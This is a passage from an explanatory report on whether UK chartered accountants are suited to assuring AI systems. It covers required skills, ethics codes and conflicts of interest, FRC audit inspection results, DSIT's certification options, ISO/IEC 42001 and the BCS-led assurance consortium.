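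On the same panel, Dan Howl of BCS wanted assurers to have a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability, a way of updating an estimate using new evidence. Suppose 5% of the claims checked by the council's system contain fraud, and the system flags 90% of those but also 10% of honest claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it would flag 45 fraudulent ones and 95 honest ones. Without that grasp of statistics, an assurer might be impressed by the 90% and not notice that about two-thirds of the flagged claimants had done nothing wrong.

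Professional scepticism depends on this kind of knowledge. A model can score very well on data it saw in training, and an auditor who does not know this will not think to ask where the test data came from. A good auditor might still suspect that a result was too high, but would need help to find out why.

Gareth James, a partner at EY, set a higher standard, saying that an assurer should at least have used AI systems and helped build them. EY gives its staff some of that experience through Client Zero, a programme in which they try AI on the firm's own systems before EY offers it to clients. A small practice would struggle to afford such a programme.

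Mark Cankett of Deloitte, speaking on a separate panel about what AI assurance is, was more confident that accountants could reuse much of what they already had. But the questions he wanted assurers to answer, as ICAEW reported them, only partly support him. Two are familiar to auditors: whether the controls suit the risks, and whether the technical documents are accurate and complete. The other two, whether the system works as intended and whether its data represents the people it will affect, often need a data scientist. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute added that an assurer must know exactly how a customer will use a system before deciding what to test. Auditors are used to learning about a client's business, but they would also have to turn that knowledge into technical tests.

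Giles Pavey's account of Unilever, at the conference's session on adoption, suggests another use for audit skills. He expected every part of the company's IT to contain AI within a year or two, which would be too many systems to examine each in depth. Unilever rates any tool that could trigger one of its three main risks red until its assurance process shows that the tool deserves a better rating. Auditors also concentrate their work where a mistake would matter most, so they could help a company decide which of its hundreds of systems need a data scientist's attention.

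### Who should lead the work?

The usual answer to doubts about technical skill is that assurance teams already hire specialists. An auditor who cannot value a pension scheme's liabilities brings in an actuary. An accountant could likewise bring in a data scientist to test the hiring tool and an employment lawyer to advise on the fairness measure. The FRC expressly allows for such teams.

It also requires the person in charge to be trained in assurance and to know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. They must understand the specialist's field well enough to agree the scope of the specialist's work and judge whether that work, including its main assumptions, is adequate. They remain responsible however much of the work the specialist does. For example, an accountant should not sign the report if they cannot explain why the data scientist chose one fairness measure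 over another.

The engagement leader does not have to be an accountant. Anyone competent may use ISAE 3000 if they meet ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as those for accountants. A data scientist with thorough training in assurance could therefore lead the work and hire an accountant to test the controls. Brundage and colleagues also wanted mixed teams, with subcontractors filling gaps. They listed expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance but not accountancy, though an accountant might contribute to the governance work.

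Accountancy firms already lead some audits that cover algorithms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which studied how the auditors approached the platforms' algorithms. These appointments show that large firms can win such work when the law creates demand for it, but not that they do it well. In *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, usd AG welcomed the German government's new criteria for AI in finance and public administration because they combine audit with technical security testing. The company has a commercial interest because it sells that testing, but the criteria do give technical specialists a substantial part of the work.

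Who should lead probably depends on what the employer wants to know. An accountant with some AI training is a natural choice to check whether the supplier follows its own procedures or has reported its figures correctly. If the question is whether the hiring tool is fair or will stay reliable after an update, most of the important judgements are technical, and the accountant may be more useful as a member of the team. Either way, the firm has to find the specialists. In ICAEW's *How to secure vital AI skills and an engaged workforce* (2025), Cankett said even large, heavily regulated institutions were struggling to find people who understood AI regulation, and he suspected that smaller businesses found it harder still.

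## Would accountancy's ethics and regulation make AI assurance trustworthy, and who will set the rules?

A chartered accountant who assesses the council's ranking system has to follow a professional code, just as in any other job. ICAEW and the other main accountancy bodies in Britain and Ireland base their codes on one from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants. CCAB's *Draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026), from a committee of five of those bodies including ICAEW, applies the international code to accountants' own use of AI. The code's five principles suit AI assurance too:

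- **Integrity:** the accountant must not put their name to a false or misleading report.
- **Objectivity:** bias and conflicts of interest must not affect the conclusion.
- **Professional competence and due care:** the accountant must have the skills for the job and keep them up to date.
- **Confidentiality:** claimants' data and the supplier's trade secrets must stay protected.
- **Professional behaviour:** the accountant must obey the law, act in the public interest and avoid discrediting the profession.

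Accountants must also look for threats to these principles. A self-review threat arises when they check a system they helped to design, and an intimidation threat arises when a supplier presses them for a favourable result. If no safeguard can reduce a threat to an acceptable level, they must decline the work or stop doing it. For the council, this is better protection than later punishment, because it keeps a compromised assurer from writing the report. A separate part of the international code requires accountants to be independent in assurance work other than audits and reviews.

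### Limits of the code

The code relies first on the accountant's own judgement. An accountant who does not know that two measures of fairness can conflict may honestly believe they are competent to assess the ranking system. Claimants are unlikely to complain to ICAEW, because they may not know that anyone assessed the system.

Regular inspection could catch poor work that nobody complains about. ICAEW and its Scottish and Irish counterparts inspected 1,252 audit files in 2025, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). Those inspections do not cover AI assurance reports, because they are not audits of accounts.

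If the council instead hired a data scientist without such duties, it could write some of them into the contract, such as a ban on conflicts of interest. It would then have to spot any breach and enforce the contract itself.

Discipline is also a weaker threat in AI assurance than in audit. If ICAEW expelled a member for a dishonest report on an AI system, that person could no longer use the title "chartered accountant" but could legally keep assessing AI. A large audit firm has more to lose, because a scandal over AI could damage its main business.

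### Firms that sell advice as well as assurance

Large accountancy firms have commercial reasons to be lenient when they assess AI. In *AI assessments*, a paper by EY and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, EY says it sells consulting and strategy services as well as assurance, and describes its teams as "at the forefront of efforts to enable successful AI adoption". A firm that earns large fees from helping companies adopt AI may not want to report that a client's AI is unfair. The client usually pays for the assessment too, and can hire another firm next time.

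Accountants can reply that other assurers have the same conflicts of interest and fewer rules for dealing with them. Clients also pay specialist testers, and many suppliers of assurance are AI developers themselves. An accountant must at least identify such conflicts and refuse the work if they are too serious.

That reply is sound, but the rules leave a lot to judgement. CCAB is most specific about clients whose accounts the firm also audits. The firm must not take management decisions for them, and CCAB warns that using an AI agent to act on a client's behalf could count as doing so. The draft sets no limit on consulting income from a supplier, and no waiting period before a firm that advised on a system can assess it. The council would be wise to ask a prospective assurer about both, and to hire and pay the assurer itself.

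### What the audit record can show

Audit provides the best evidence of whether accountancy firms follow their rules, because the FRC inspects their audits of listed companies, banks and some insurers and publishes the results. In 2025/26 it inspected 116 audits and found that 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier. Three needed significant improvements, down from ten.

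At the six largest firms, 83% of the inspected audits reached that standard, compared with 46% at other firms, although the FRC inspected only 13 audits there. Among the six, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each scored at least 89%, and BDO scored 50%.

The FRC found problems with ethics and independence in 36% of the inspections that covered them, down from 53%. The numbers are small, with two serious findings and three lesser ones, but a code of ethics evidently does not prevent every lapse, even at firms under close supervision.

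Auditors had most trouble with impairment, which means deciding whether an asset is worth less than the accounts state. The FRC found problems in 49% of the inspections that covered it, most often because auditors had not properly evaluated or challenged important assumptions and judgements. Firms blamed poor audits in general on habits such as relying on the previous year's work and favouring evidence that confirmed what they already believed. An AI supplier's claim of fairness also rests on assumptions, such as which past decisions were correct. Accountants would therefore most need professional scepticism when testing assumptions, where auditors often show too little of it.

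The audit record shows how well firms gather evidence, question managers and stay independent when a regulator checks them, but not whether accountants are good at assessing AI. Between 2021/22 and 2025/26, the share of audits reaching the FRC's standard rose from 74% to 83% at the largest firms and from 22% to 46% at the others. Inspections may have helped, though the figures don't prove it. AI assurance has no equivalent inspections, so the council should not assume that a firm with good audit results takes the same care over AI.

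### The government's three options

In its Roadmap, DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. The first is to check the people who do it, through either professional certification, where someone studies a subject and earns a certificate, or registration, where their existing skills and experience are assessed against professional standards. The second, process certification, checks a method, such as a way of auditing a system for bias. The third, accreditation, checks the organisation. In the UK, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this by confirming that bodies offering tests or certificates are competent and impartial.

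| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback | What it would mean for accountants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Buyers can see that an assurer has suitable skills | It needs good training and qualifications, which are still patchy | They would probably need a new credential, perhaps with credit for audit experience |
| Process certification | Different assurers test in a consistent way | It is slow and costly, and may fix methods before experts agree on them | They could use a certified method, but their title would not certify it |
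| Accreditation | Firms gain a recognised mark of quality | Few suitable standards exist yet | Their firm would have to pass an assessment, whatever its staff's qualifications |

DSIT chose professional certification or registration as the best option for the near term and judged the market too young for the other two to work well. It pointed to cyber security, where certifying a product under one international scheme took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. It also thought it might be too early to set up a regulated industry body for AI assurance.

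DSIT suggested starting certification with AI auditing, which it considered relatively mature. "Auditing" here means assessing AI systems, so the suggestion does not favour accountants. DSIT's list of fields whose training might help people enter the profession included internal auditing, cyber security, data science, software development and privacy. DSIT did not mention the audit of company accounts, though the list was not meant to be complete.

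The choice partly suits ICAEW, which already trains individuals, holds them to a code and disciplines them. But if the government succeeds, a data scientist on the new register would also have a code to follow and a credential to show the council. Accountants' ethical rules would then distinguish them less from their competitors.

### Other routes to trust

BCS, the professional body for IT, wants a system of individual registration much like the one DSIT chose. It recommends that AI practitioners be professionally registered, ideally with chartered status, and that organisations' use of AI be independently audited. BCS said the Roadmap reflected its members' long-standing recommendations. O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, was still making the case for professional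 standards in September 2026.

BCS's proposal covers people who build and run AI as well as those who check it. The council might benefit more from a competent, accountable engineer at the supplier than from an assurer who finds the mistakes later. But like ICAEW, BCS is recommending something it can provide, since it offers membership and professional credentials.

Another route is to certify the supplier's management of AI against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that sets requirements for establishing, running and improving the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. A certification body such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) would check the supplier, and UKAS would check the certification body. DSIT reported in September 2025 that UKAS was piloting accreditation for this work.

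The extra layer of checking is an advantage over an accountant's AI report, which no outside body routinely inspects. But a certificate for the supplier's management system would not show whether the ranking treats claimants fairly. BSI also tests algorithms, models and datasets directly, which would be closer to what the council needs.

ACCA and EY's paper, which EY (2025) announced in August, shows that accountants can work with ISO/IEC 42001 instead of competing with it. An accountant could carry out an ISAE 3000 engagement using the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 as the criteria. The result would not be accredited certification and would have the same gap on fairness to claimants.

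ACCA and EY divide AI assessments into three types, covering governance, compliance with rules, and performance. They want assessors to be competent, objective and professionally accountable, and cite the international accountancy code as an example of a suitable standard. They do not propose reserving the work for accountants.

In the paper's foreword, the International Federation of Accountants goes further and says that accountants are "already equipped to evaluate systems". It gives no evidence from AI assessments, and neither did ICAEW when it made a similar claim in 2023.

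### The Consortium

The job of developing rules for the new profession has gone to the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which DSIT convened in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS leads it. BCS named these founding members:

- BCS itself
- UKAS
- BSI
- the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement
- the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society
- the Chartered Quality Institute
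- Adam Leon Smith, an independent expert
- Professor Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton

The list of core members includes no accountancy body. The vice-chair, BCS chief executive Sharron Gunn, is a chartered accountant, but she represents BCS. The Consortium also has observers and an industry advisory group led by the trade association techUK. BCS's pages about the Consortium don't name the observers or the advisory group's members, so ICAEW could be among them. The list gives no reason for ICAEW's absence and is not evidence that anyone excluded it.

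BCS has set out five workstreams, each with something to produce in the first year:

| Workstream | First-year output |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of what AI assurers need to know and be able to do |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code and a process for registering people |
| Information access | Requirements for the information that assurers need from clients |
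| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on data standards and on fitting UK rules with those of other countries |
| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth, adoption and the path to a recognised profession |

The first two matter most to accountants. An auditor might need only extra training in AI if the skills framework credits experience in controls and evidence, but many accountants could need years of study to qualify if it requires every assurer to be able to test models. A framework with separate roles would suit the mixed teams that AI assurance seems to need, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says the Consortium will map what good work looks like "across different assurance roles".

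The code of ethics could overlap with accountants' existing code or add to it. BCS expects it to cover behaviour, independence and accountability, and considers a professional register a likely way for assurers to show that they follow it. But unless someone inspects assurers' work and can remove them from the register, the council would know only that an assurer had promised to follow the code.

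Several Consortium members have commercial or institutional interests in the result. BCS offers professional credentials, BSI sells testing and certification, and UKAS accredits certification bodies. ICAEW's 2023 concern about technology companies writing their own rules also applies to these bodies, though less strongly, as it would to ICAEW if it had a seat. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the independent experts may provide some balance.

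The Consortium's work was still under way in September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). A techUK event that month was due to compare the emerging skills framework with practitioners' experience. The Consortium does not appear to have published a draft of the framework or the code by early December, so outsiders cannot yet tell how either will treat accountants.

### A register for sustainability assurance

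The UK government has handled a similar question in sustainability reporting, where accountants compete with environmental specialists to check what companies publish about matters such as their carbon emissions. In *Developing an oversight regime for assurance of sustainability-related financial disclosures* (2026), ministers decided on a voluntary register open to any profession. Of 99 respondents to the consultation, 82 supported a voluntary register and 74 agreed with opening it to all professions. Five opposed this, pointing to other countries that reserve the work for financial auditors.

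Accountants had a stronger claim to sustainability assurance than they have to AI assurance. Sustainability information often appears in the same annual report as the accounts, and the FRC, which already oversees auditors, runs the register. ICAEW's *Assurance of sustainability reporting* (2025) described "strong synergies" with the statutory auditor's role. ICAEW still supported voluntary registration in the short term, as it recalled in *UK voluntary sustainability assurance oversight regime announced*. If the government would not reserve sustainability assurance for accountants, it is unlikely to reserve AI assurance for them.

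The register has also taken longer than planned. The government wanted an interim version by mid-2026, but the FRC has only just opened applications. They close on 9 February 2027, and the register will become public in March, according to Business Quarter's *FRC opens sustainability assurance provider register* (2026).

*The UK's new voluntary sustainability assurance register expected later in 2026* (2026), from ICAS, the Scottish chartered accountants' body, says that firms will not need to be on the register to do sustainability assurance work. Alex Russell of ICAEW therefore overstated the register's role in expecting it to make clear "who can deliver those engagements". ICAS also expected the FRC not to evaluate providers, whereas Business Quarter says the FRC will assess applications. The FRC does not endorse the firms it lists, and it will probably check that applicants meet basic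 entry conditions without judging the quality of their assurance.

Respondents to the government's consultation worried that a voluntary register would create a two-tier market, with poor assurers staying off it, and the same could happen with AI. A register would then work only if buyers insisted on it, for instance if the council accepted reports only from registered assurers. techUK says that procurement teams are beginning to make AI governance a contractual obligation and that insurers are considering assurance when they decide on cover. Those buyers and insurers could have more influence than the Consortium over whether a chartered accountant's existing credentials are enough.
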